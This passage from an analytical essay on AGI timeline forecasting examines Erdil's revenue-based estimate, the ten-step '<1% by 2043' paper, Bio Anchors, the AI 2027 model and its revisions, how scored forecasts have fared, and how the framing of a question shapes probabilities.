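A 10% slowdown gives a wait of ten years, and a slowdown of about 25% gives a wait of twenty. Whether this argument supports a long timeline therefore depends on the size of the slowdown.

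The last column restarts the calculation from recent results. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 2026, up 103% in a year. Annualised revenue rose from $228 billion to $463 billion, nearly three times the increase that the straight line predicted. Growth may still slow, as it did after a decade of the internet boom. But Erdil's main sign that Nvidia's growth was already slowing was that revenue rose by about the same amount each quarter, and it no longer does.

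A commenter on Sharmake's repost of the essay also disputed the choice of Nvidia, objecting that its revenue measures what companies put into AI and is weak evidence of how much work AI does for them. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, instead used the revenue of AI companies, which was about $20 billion a year in spring 2025 and tripling annually. If those companies keep a tenth of the value they create, full automation of remote work corresponds to revenue of $2 trillion, which the trend would reach in late 2029. Greenblatt has a low opinion of this method too, and gave the trend only about a 30% chance of lasting that long. But changing the revenue series and threshold cut the wait from seven or eight years to a little over four, assuming growth doesn't slow.

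### Can AI speed up its own development?

Erdil's forecast also depends on his doubts about a "software-only singularity", in which AI takes over AI research and improves its own software explosively without needing many more chips. He thinks a researcher's job is messy enough that automating it won't be much easier than automating other remote work. Research also needs experiments, and extra thinking can't replace the computing power and data they use. Many improvements to algorithms only work at large scale, so they might run out if computing power stopped growing.

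Erdil admits that these arguments are "not very strong". He gives a 10% chance that, for at least a few months in the next decade, algorithms will improve ten times as fast as they do now while the world's stock of AI computing power no more than doubles.

Greenblatt agrees that AI research isn't fundamentally much easier to automate, but expects companies to automate it first because they want to and have the most data and expertise in it. He also objects that Erdil's forecast leaves out AI that is much faster or cleverer than any human. Companies can already pay extra to run a model more than ten times as fast, and would do so wherever speed was most valuable. AI might then be far better than people at a few important jobs well before it could do every job. Greenblatt put the chance of full automation of remote work within ten years at 65% to 70%.

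This disagreement could account for most of the gap between Greenblatt and Erdil. Suppose a software-only acceleration would always bring full automation within the decade. Then 10 points of Erdil's 30% come from the acceleration, and the other 20 come from the 90% of cases without it, in which full automation has a 22% chance. Someone who gave the acceleration even odds but otherwise agreed with Erdil would get 50% + 0.5 × 22%, or 61%.

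Erdil would probably reply that research needs both labour and computing power, so adding more of only one soon stops helping. Speeding all researchers up fiftyfold might then do little good, even though slowing them down fiftyfold would do great damage. This view is coherent, but it holds only if today's mix of researchers and chips is near the point where extra labour stops being useful, and Erdil gives little reason to think it is.

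The evidence since 2025 is mixed. METR estimates that AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as before, which suggests that AI does speed up research, but a twofold increase is far from a tenfold one. The podcaster Rob Wiblin notes in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that Anthropic's research team has grown from tens of people to thousands without radically speeding up its progress. That fits Erdil's view that computing power is the tighter limit, although a thousand ordinary researchers may not be a good guide to what one much faster or cleverer researcher could do.

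### Tasks that people find easy

Arithmetic is easy for computers and walking is hard, while the reverse is true for people. This is called Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist whose forecast for 2010 failed, and a common explanation is that evolution has had far longer to improve walking than arithmetic. Erdil infers that AI's advantage will shrink as it takes on work that suits the human brain. He says computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but only about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at researching a question online.

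He therefore expects that AI will at first need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaces. He estimates that a brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. By that measure, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 matched only four million brains. If chip prices keep falling at the present rate and the world spends $10 trillion a year on AI computing, AI's total computing power in 20 years would be about ten times that of all human brains.

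As with revenue, the date depends on when growth slows. Wiblin says the world's available computing power is tripling every year. At that pace, it would match the computing power of all human brains about seven years after the end of 2024, or in early 2032. Spending can't triple indefinitely, so Erdil may be right to expect a longer wait, but most of that wait comes from the expected slowdown rather than from the comparison with brains.

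Erdil also pointed out that AI revenue was only about $10,000 a year per H100 (a standard Nvidia chip) or equivalent. That figure had stayed roughly constant since ChatGPT appeared, even though the models had become much better. This may be changing. Wiblin reports that the price of renting an H100 rose by 50% between December 2025 and July 2026, even though many better chips had arrived.

Recent evidence on messy work supports Erdil. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best models scored 65% on average. Wiblin describes a Stockholm café whose AI manager ordered 120 eggs although the café had no way to cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months.

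AI performs far better when a computer can check the answer. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time on some software tasks that take a person years or even decades, as long as they were easy to check and needed few new ideas. AI is also getting better at messy work. In a simulated vending-machine business, the best models made about $1,000 in 2025 and about $10,000 a year later, though the test's designers think a good human player could make over $60,000. Erdil's forecast depends heavily on whether the gap between AI's performance on messy work and on easily checked work is closing, and Wiblin says nobody has a good way to measure that.

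Erdil doesn't appear to have published a revised date for remote work. In 2025 he co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, with Tamay Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett. Outsource Accelerator reported that year that Erdil and Besiroglu expected full automation to take 20 to 30 years, and Barnett 10 to 20. In October 2025 the three wrote in *Life after work* that the automation of all human labour is inevitable, which is compatible with any of those dates.

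### Ten steps to 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) for an Open Philanthropy contest. Their milestone is AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. They list ten things that must happen by 2043 and estimate the chance of each, given that the earlier ones happen.

| Required event | Chance | Product so far |
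|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running AGI costs under $25 an hour for one person's work | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and make them in bulk | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
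| Delays caused by AI don't derail it | 90% | 0.7% |
| Wars don't derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

None of these numbers looks extreme, and seven of the ten are 60% or higher. But multiplying ten numbers magnifies any error that they share:

| Change to all ten steps | Chance by 2043 |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points lower | 0.03% |
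| As published | 0.4% |
| 10 points higher (up to 100%) | 2.3% |
| Chance of failure halved | 12% |

Few people could say whether the chance that regulation won't derail AI development is 70% or 80%. If all the guesses in the forecast are off by ten percentage points in the same direction, the final estimate rises by a factor of six or falls by a factor of thirteen.

Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. A forecaster can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps, because people rarely give any single step a probability close to 100%. Success at one step also makes the next more likely. Suppose five steps each have a 50% chance. If they are independent, the chance of all five is 3%. Now suppose they all depend on whether AI greatly speeds up research. Each step has a 90% chance if it does and a 10% chance if it doesn't. With even odds on the speed-up, each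 step still has a 50% chance on its own, but the chance of all five is 30%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about this problem, so they estimated each step assuming the earlier ones had succeeded. They say their figure for chips and electricity would otherwise have been much lower than 46%. The dispute is therefore about whether they adjusted enough, and one of them accepted that they may not have done so for war. Much of the war risk came from a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. If chip production has already grown massively, as the fifth step requires, Taiwan probably matters much less.

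Critics also object that the steps can substitute for each other. If algorithms become a hundred times more efficient, the world needs a hundredth of the chips. By analogy, if a student has to beat the average in each of five independent exam papers, the chance of passing is 1/32. If only the total has to beat the average, a good paper can make up for a bad one and the chance is about 1/2.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders have a partial answer, because their milestone includes nearly all physical work, and clever software can't replace robots there. They say they would have given higher probabilities for AI that was only as smart as people. Recent evidence on robots supports them. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) finds that robots can do three quarters of physical job tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, but compete with human workers on cost for only 0.3% of job tasks.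 If robot prices keep falling as they have, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. On this evidence 60% looks high, unless AI speeds up robot development.

The 16% for running costs has weaker support. One critic read the paper as implying that a brain does at least 10<sup>20</sup> useful operations a second, a hundred thousand times Erdil's figure. If so, matching the brain's visual system should take millions of times more computing power than anyone has used, yet AI already matches people on many visual tests. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders denied assuming that AI must simulate neurons precisely. Still, raising the 16% to 50% would triple their final answer to 1.2%.

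The list also includes five kinds of event that could slow progress but none that could speed it up. A critic suggested three: an international race to build AGI, an expensive early AGI that makes scientific breakthroughs, and an economic boom that increases investment. If each had a 5% chance of putting the world back on course, the final probability would rise from 0.4% to over 14%. Even a 1% chance each would raise it to about 3%. The critic acknowledged that getting back on course is less likely if the world is decades behind schedule. One of the paper's authors replied that they hadn't explicitly given these scenarios any probability and that doing so was "very reasonable".

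### Hidden assumptions and disputed ones

Both forecasts disclose their assumptions well. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put a number on every step. Erdil lists his main disagreements with other forecasters near the start of his essay, so Greenblatt could compare his own 65% to 70% with Erdil's 30% and argue about the reasons for the difference. Erdil's 10% for a software-only singularity is open to dispute, like Davidson's 1/300, but he states it explicitly.

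Even so, each forecast contains something close to a hidden assumption. Erdil states his 30% slowdown openly but tells readers that its size doesn't matter, although it can move the result from ten years to twenty-six. He supported it with one historical comparison and a trend in Nvidia's revenue that has since broken. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders disclose all ten of their probabilities but not the premise that no unexpected event will speed AI up. That premise could change their answer by a factor of eight or more, and they offered no evidence for it. It was easy to miss because the list of probabilities looked complete.

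The same technique can produce short timelines. Someone who gives each of ten routes to AGI a 20% chance of success and treats the routes as independent will calculate an 89% chance that at least one succeeds. They could disclose every number without stating their most important assumption, that no single obstacle, such as a shortage of chips, will block all ten.

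## How assumptions on both sides have fared

Enough time has passed to check some of the numbers behind earlier forecasts. People with long timelines have made the larger errors about the pace of AI capabilities, mostly by expecting too little progress. People with short timelines have instead erred by relying on growth curves with little support. The many forecasters who expected small economic effects by now have been right.

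### Bio Anchors

Bio Anchors, a 2020 report that Ajeya Cotra wrote while working at Open Philanthropy, was the most influential long forecast of the early 2020s. Its median date for transformative AI was around 2050.

Cotra compared the computation needed to train such an AI with the computation developers could afford each year. Nobody knew the first quantity, so she made several guesses based on biology and called them anchors. Some started from the computing power of a human brain and varied with how far ahead the AI had to plan, from seconds to years. The most extreme used all the computation that animals' nervous systems have performed during evolution. She combined the anchors in a weighted average. For the second quantity, she projected spending on AI, the price of computing and the efficiency of algorithms.

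If AI has *D* factors of ten to cross and effective compute multiplies by *g* each year, the wait in years is

*D* / log<sub>10</sub> *g*.

GPT-3, the most advanced model in 2020, took about 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train, and the forecasting model's typical requirement was about a trillion times higher.

In 2025 John Crox used data from Epoch AI to compare the model's inputs with what had happened since. He was checking Tom Davidson's 2023 update of the model, but most of the results apply to Cotra's version too. Astral Codex Ten reports that effective compute was forecast to grow 3.6-fold a year and actually grew 10.7-fold. Growing by twelve factors of ten takes about 22 years at the first rate and about 12 at the second.

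Most of the error was in the forecast of algorithmic efficiency, which Cotra and Davidson expected to improve by about 30% a year but which tripled each year. Their total of 3.6 implies that they expected the computation used in the largest training runs to grow about 2.8-fold a year, much closer to the actual 3.6-fold.

| Correction | Growth in effective compute per year | Time to cross twelve factors of ten |
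|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6-fold | 22 years |
| Computation only | 4.7-fold | 18 years |
| Algorithms only | 8.3-fold | 13 years |
| Both | 10.7-fold | 12 years |

Cotra had warned readers that she had done very little research on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. Her chief source was the ImageNet study that Davidson also used, in which the computation needed for a fixed score halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold gain each year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI. She reasoned that researchers can work directly on a narrow test but not on a system that nobody has built. The argument was sensible, but it moved the estimate in the wrong direction. Later research found that algorithms improve far faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found the simple gains. Using the ImageNet figure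 unadjusted would have shortened the crossing from 22 years to 18.

So the assumption was not hidden, but it strongly affected the date and rested mainly on one study. In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, noticed another problem. The model used fixed values for algorithmic progress and the fall in computing prices, when it should have drawn them from a range. That made its forecast overconfident, and it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median forecast.

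When Crox put the corrected figures into Davidson's version, its median moved from 2043 to 2030. Astral Codex Ten takes this as a sign that the method was good, since 2030 is close to what many forecasters now expect, but those forecasts could also be wrong. Events have tested the model's growth rates but hardly its anchors, because nobody will know how much computation AGI needs until someone builds it.

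### The critics of Bio Anchors

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Bio Anchors mostly repackaged the assumption that Moore's law would continue, because with enough growth in computing, even a rerun of evolution eventually becomes feasible. More generally, nostalgebraist argued that a complicated model can depend on one or two rough guesses, and mentioned algorithmic progress as another example. The Moore's law assumption turned out not to be the problem, and the guess about algorithmic progress mattered most.

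Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the anchors themselves. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he argued that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than physics allows, so a well-designed mind could manage with much less computing power than a brain. He expected AGI to come from some method that Cotra's parameters didn't describe. He also found her median of thirty years away suspicious, because forecasters have so often predicted AGI in thirty years.

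Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, replied that Bio Anchors estimated when one expensive route to AGI would become affordable, without assuming that AGI would come from current methods. If somebody found a cheaper route first, AGI would arrive sooner, so the estimate was a soft upper limit on how long AGI would take. As for the thirty years, Karnofsky thought that "a few decades" had been a good guess throughout the previous few decades. He even found Moravec's failed date of 2010 impressive for a prediction from 1988, when most people would have said that AI was nowhere close.

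An upper limit holds only if the expensive approach works. Yudkowsky doubted it would, and suspected that a GPT-style model scaled up to the size of a brain would level off not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to the GPT design was a strong contender. Karnofsky's view has fared better, because language models have gone far beyond GPT-3 and developers achieved this by adding new kinds of training to the same basic design.

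Yudkowsky has done better than Karnofsky on AI timelines, if current forecasts are any guide. Karnofsky's median was about 2060. Yudkowsky gave no median, but he argued that either deep learning would succeed well before 2050 or researchers would find something better by then. He was wrong to expect language models to stall, but his overall forecast didn't depend on that.

Karnofsky's reply also contains a premise that makes timelines longer. If Bio Anchors gives an upper limit, a best guess should be earlier. Cotra instead treated the result as a rough central estimate, partly because obstacles outside the model might cause delays. Karnofsky acknowledged that he also leans towards later dates because of a general burden of proof, and that this, together with a lack of strong arguments for early dates, made up most of his case against shorter timelines. But a burden of proof is a rule about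 who has to persuade whom, so it isn't evidence about when AI will arrive. Someone planning for the risks could just as reasonably place the burden on people who say there is plenty of time.

### The model behind AI 2027

The timelines model behind *AI 2027* had the same weakness as Bio Anchors, with the opposite effect. It also fixed an influential quantity at a single value. On the branch where doubling times shrank, each was 10% shorter than the last, and this fixed rate guaranteed an early date.

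titotal's critique of the model went beyond this curve. titotal fitted METR's data with two accelerating curves that matched the past almost equally well. One reached an infinite task length by 2030, and the other reached only a few months. titotal also ran part of the model backwards. It implied that AI had sped up research since 2022 by much more than the 3% to 30% that one of the forecasters had estimated.

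The authors preferred a second method, which started from the date when AI would match the best human performance on a set of research-engineering tasks called RE-Bench. In their write-up, they fitted a curve to past scores to predict that date. But the simulation instead used dates that the forecasters had entered themselves, which peaked about half a year earlier. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, said the curve had informed their choices, but a reader could still have thought the data influenced the dates more than they did.

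Lifland accepted several corrections but defended the exercise. He argued that anyone forecasting AGI has to guess some important quantities, and that publishing the guesses makes the reasoning easier to examine. He also thought a more rigorous model would have led to similar conclusions about how plausible AGI by 2027 was.

The first replacement, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had, largely because its authors now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. The old model had given a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Lifland had moved his own forecast to 2030 to allow for mistakes he hadn't found. In August 2026 he wrote on the project's blog that 2030 now looked closer to the truth.

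In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, Lifland recalled giving 45% of the weight to an accelerating curve in the original model. He now gives it 90%, with a wide range for how strongly it accelerates. He reasons that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of any length, so its time horizon must eventually become infinite. He also thinks that moving from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks takes fewer new skills than moving from one minute to five. These are reasons to expect the curve to bend upwards at some point, but they don't establish when. Lifland agrees that the curve's shape is very hard to set and calls this perhaps the method's biggest limitation.

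In August the authors therefore added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. If AI lets them finish their work twice as fast, the speed-up is 2. The method assumes that the speed-up minus one doubles at regular intervals. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated a present speed-up of 2 and a doubling time of five months. He thought a speed-up of 20 would correspond to an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The wait is then

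5 × log<sub>2</sub>((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) = 21 months,

which gives a date in spring 2028. If AI currently speeds programmers up by only 4%, roughly the lowest figure Kokotajlo finds credible, the wait is 44 months and the date is spring 2030. On the branch that titotal criticised, the starting point made no difference to when the curve reached infinity. Here it moves the date by two years, as it should.

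A third method used AI companies' revenue, and all three gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found encouraging. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three. They acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their existing views. Kokotajlo also chose his doubling time partly by deferring to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt.

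### How forecasts have moved

When they published the scenario, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their medians were somewhat later. Since then their forecasts have moved in both directions. After the later dates of December 2025 came two large moves towards earlier ones:

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
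|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Even odds before 2029 | – |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 | Probably in 2027 |

*Dates for 2025 and April 2026 are medians.*

A superhuman AI researcher is an AI that a company would choose over the world's best human research team working without AI. This is a harder milestone than an automated coder, so comparing the dates alone understates how far the forecasts moved.

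The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives two main causes for the April change. METR's time horizons were growing faster than the authors had expected, and Kokotajlo was so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder needs from three years to one. Kokotajlo's revision was a judgement about how far AI still had to go, which METR's measurements couldn't settle.

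The November change came mainly from METR's estimate that AI was advancing about twice as fast as before at Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI's contribution was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Their August model therefore underestimated the pace of progress, although critics usually accuse the group of overestimating it. They now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 if nobody deliberately slows it down.

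That is a large change to base mostly on one report. At the low end of METR's range, a similar calculation gives an AI contribution of only about 1.2 times. Lifland and colleagues checked their result against several simple extrapolations, which mostly put the arrival of a superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. But several of those extrapolations started from the same estimate or from Anthropic's reports about its own work.

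Other forecasters have moved in the same direction, as Helen Toner's remark about the shrinking meaning of "long" suggests. Cotra moved her forecast to 2040 in 2022. But a large group still expects a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, gives results from a panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. The institute asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile across non-physical work. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

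The definition can't explain much of the gap. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), it covers the kind of work that Lifland and colleagues think AI may well automate before 2028, and it allows AI to cost up to five times as much as a person. The survey's date may explain some of the gap, since the panel answered between April 20 and May 11, before most of the year's results in mathematics and before METR's November report.

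### Scored forecasts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By 2025 it could score 38 of the 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress, while experts had given 24.6%. AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought only 2.3% likely by then.

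The same people expected too much of green technology, so this wasn't general caution about technology. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert predicted $3.50. It actually cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.6 million from experts. Across all the scored questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended current trends.

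Forecasts made closer to the event have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares predictions for the end of 2025 with the outcomes. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and AI scored 40.7%. Forecasts were less accurate for Cybench, which tests hacking skills.

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that superforecasters and the public were the furthest behind, that AI experts were less so, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. These are some of the results from the three reviews:

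| Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 (experts, 2022) | 8.6% chance | Happened in July 2025 |
| Cybench score at the end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
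| Large effects on GDP and employment | Not yet | Not yet |

The biggest misses were in mathematics. According to Todd, the median forecast in a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. A year later, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. Todd reports that AI solved one, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. He had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

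Not all of these misses are independent. Todd traces many of his own to misjudging whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue. He often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, and AI stayed on the new one. Anyone who did the same would have underestimated progress on several benchmarks at once, so ten misses might reflect only one or two mistaken assumptions.

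The *AI 2027* scenario has been fairly accurate for such an aggressive forecast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August, with more data, the estimate was 70% to 90%. Revenue was higher than predicted. In the scenario, the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. The political predictions were less accurate. The scenario had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and there is no sign that it did.

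### Better AI and a changed economy

Forecasters who underestimated AI's abilities were mostly right about the economy. Todd wrote in March 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while, and it has. AI companies' revenue grew faster than superforecasters expected, but even $100 billion a year is less than a thousandth of what the world produces.

The economy may follow progress on benchmarks after a delay, because companies need time to reorganise their work around AI, or the abilities that benchmarks measure may not be the ones that would transform the economy. The forecasting record so far fits both explanations.

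Greenblatt has found a gap that partly supports the second reading. In a post for Redwood Research, he writes that he had expected AI's time horizon to be about four times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks, but it turned out to be about 20 times as long. On ordinary tasks inside AI companies, the horizon was only a half to a third as long as on METR's. AI's horizon was therefore 40 to 60 times as long on the easily checked tasks as on the ordinary ones.

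Exponential growth can close this gap quickly, because a factor of 40 to 60 is between five and six doublings. If time horizons on everyday work double every 3.6 months, they will reach today's level on easily checked tasks in less than two years. If they double every seven months, it will take a little over three years. The gap only supports a long timeline if these horizons are growing much more slowly, or if a transformed economy needs something that longer time horizons don't provide.

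People also disagree about what would happen if AI took over AI research, the event at the centre of many short timelines. Some expect the resulting acceleration to transform the economy, while others doubt that the effects would be so dramatic. Someone could therefore accept the AI Futures Project's dates for a superhuman researcher and still expect transformative AI much later. Because of this disagreement, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters.

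### What the misses say about dates

Forecasters' record of underestimating benchmark scores is good evidence that AI has improved faster than people expected. To get a date from that record, we also need to know how much improvement is left. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI has ten steps to go and takes one every two years, so the wait is 20 years. If AI turns out to take a step every year, the wait falls to ten years. But if the forecaster also learns that there were 20 steps to go, the wait is 20 years again.

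Forecasters have had reason to revise their views of the distance to AGI in both directions. Todd predicted that AI would score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, and it reached 94% by September 2026. Progress that was expected to take years took months, yet AI that nearly solves FrontierMath has not transformed the economy. Anyone who had treated that score as a sign that AGI was close should now think it was further away than it looked. Kokotajlo revised in the other direction when he lowered his estimate of the time horizon that an automated coder needs. Benchmark scores are much better evidence of how fast AI is improving than of how far it still has to go, and a short timeline needs a claim about both.

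In the 2022 tournament, the institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their views about long-term risks, so readers can't tell from the scores whose long-term views to trust. But the questions covered several subjects besides AI, and someone who forecasts AI progress and keeps underestimating it has a more specific reason to reconsider.

Failed short-timeline predictions don't prove that long timelines are right. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had scored five bold public predictions by September, and only the one about an Olympiad gold medal had come true. Geoffrey Hinton's warning that radiologists would soon be obsolete proved wrong, as did Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are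 more likely than average to be wrong. Other forecasts are hard to grade. In October 2026 the annual *State of AI Report* predicted "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, and Lee points out that it is unclear how anyone could grade that in a year's time.

A missed date can count heavily against a forecaster who was confident in it, but only slightly against one who spread the probability over many years. Suppose that in 2021 someone gave AGI a 10% chance by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by the end of 2036. If 2026 ends without AGI, the chance by 2036 falls only to (50 − 10)/(100 − 10), or 44%. Now suppose we thought two theories equally likely, one that gave AGI an 80% chance by the end of 2026 and another that gave it 5%. After the same failure, the chance that the first theory is right falls from 50% to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.95), or 17%.

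## Can any forecast be independent of its framing?

The calculation about two theories of AGI began by giving them even odds. This follows the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give possibilities equal probabilities when we have no reason to think one more likely than another. The rule works well for dice, but for a continuous quantity, such as a length or a date, its answer depends on how we describe the quantity.

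### The cube factory

In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave a well-known example of how the same information can lead to different probabilities. A factory makes iron cubes with edges up to 2 centimetres long, and we know nothing else about them. If we spread belief evenly over edge length, the probability that the next cube has an edge of 1 centimetre or less is 1/2. But a cube with a 1-centimetre edge has a face area of 1 square centimetre, out of a possible 4, and a volume of 1 cubic centimetre, out of a possible 8. Spreading belief evenly over face area therefore gives 1/4, and spreading it evenly over volume gives 1/8.

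Joseph Bertrand had published a similar paradox a century earlier. He asked how likely it is that a line drawn at random across a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside it. The answer is 1/3 if we choose the line's two ends at random on the circumference, 1/2 if we choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random anywhere inside the circle.

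These cases are harder than the toy example of Anna and Ben, whose units were interchangeable and who disagreed only about how far the range extended. Everyone agrees about the range of the cubes, and people can agree about the range of timelines too. Suppose we all accept that AGI is between 1 and 100 years away. We could describe our uncertainty by the length of the wait, or by the pace of progress, meaning the share of the distance from today's AI to AGI that researchers cover each year. A wait of 100 years is a pace of 1% a year, and a wait of one year is a pace of 100%.

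| Belief spread evenly over | Chance of AGI within ten years |
|---|---|
| The wait in years | 9% |
| The wait in factors of ten | 50% |
| The yearly pace | 91% |

In a range of 1 to 100 years, the part below ten years covers 9 of the 99 years. On a logarithmic scale, ten years is the midpoint. Paces of 10% to 100% a year would bring AGI within ten years, and they cover 90 of the 99 percentage points between 1% and 100%.

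Harold Jeffreys and E. T. Jaynes, who worked on the foundations of probability, would have chosen the middle row. For a positive quantity of unknown size, they recommended spreading belief evenly over its logarithm. This gives the same answer for the wait as for the pace, and the same answer for a cube's edge as for its volume. But it requires a limit at each end, because zero has no logarithm, and the answer depends on those limits. Lowering the shortest possible wait from a year to a month raises the 50% to 68%. Raising the longest to 1,000 years instead lowers the 50% to 33%.

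The philosopher John Norton thinks it is a mistake to represent ignorance with a probability distribution at all. His argument in *Ignorance and Indifference* (2008) can be illustrated with three possibilities: AGI arrives before 2050, between 2050 and 2099, or after 2099, if ever. Someone who is completely ignorant has no more reason to expect the first than the second. They also have no more reason to expect "before 2050" than "not before 2050", which combines the second and third. They should therefore believe the first to the same degree as the second alone, and to the same degree as the second and third together. Since the probabilities of separate possibilities add up, these degrees of belief can be probabilities only if the third possibility has a probability of zero. Norton concludes that complete ignorance means the same degree of belief in everything that is neither certain nor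 impossible, which no probability distribution allows.

Forecasters aren't completely ignorant about AI, so this is no reason for them to stop giving probabilities. But any probability they give, whether 50% or 10%, has to come from something they know or assume.

### Choosing a reference class

Even a base rate, which comes from counting past cases, depends on how the forecaster classifies the event, because every event belongs to many classes. An insurer who wants the chance that a customer will live to 80 gets one frequency for women, another for non-smokers and another for people with her job. Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that this problem affects every account of probability informative enough to guide decisions, including those that don't define probability as a frequency. Part of his solution is to treat all probabilities as conditional.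 On this view, the customer has one chance of reaching 80 given that she doesn't smoke and another given her job, but no unconditional chance. He concedes that anyone using these probabilities still has to decide which to rely on.

The usual advice is to use the narrowest reference class with enough cases to count. That works for insurers, who have millions of customers, but AGI is the only member of its narrowest class. Forecasters have to use broader classes and quantities they think are related, and the results vary widely. Davidson's central estimates ran from 4% to 15% depending on the unit. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, list median dates from several published models: 2052 for Bio Anchors, 2064 for a model based on copying a human brain in software, after 2100 for Davidson's, and after 3000 for one based on counting insights.

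### How wording changes experts' answers

The cube factory concerns what a reasonable person could believe, while surveys test whether experts have an opinion that stays the same however the question is asked. AI Impacts, a research group, has built such a test into its surveys of AI researchers since 2016. It ran the most recent one in 2024, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, still treats the 2023 results as the latest from a large expert survey.

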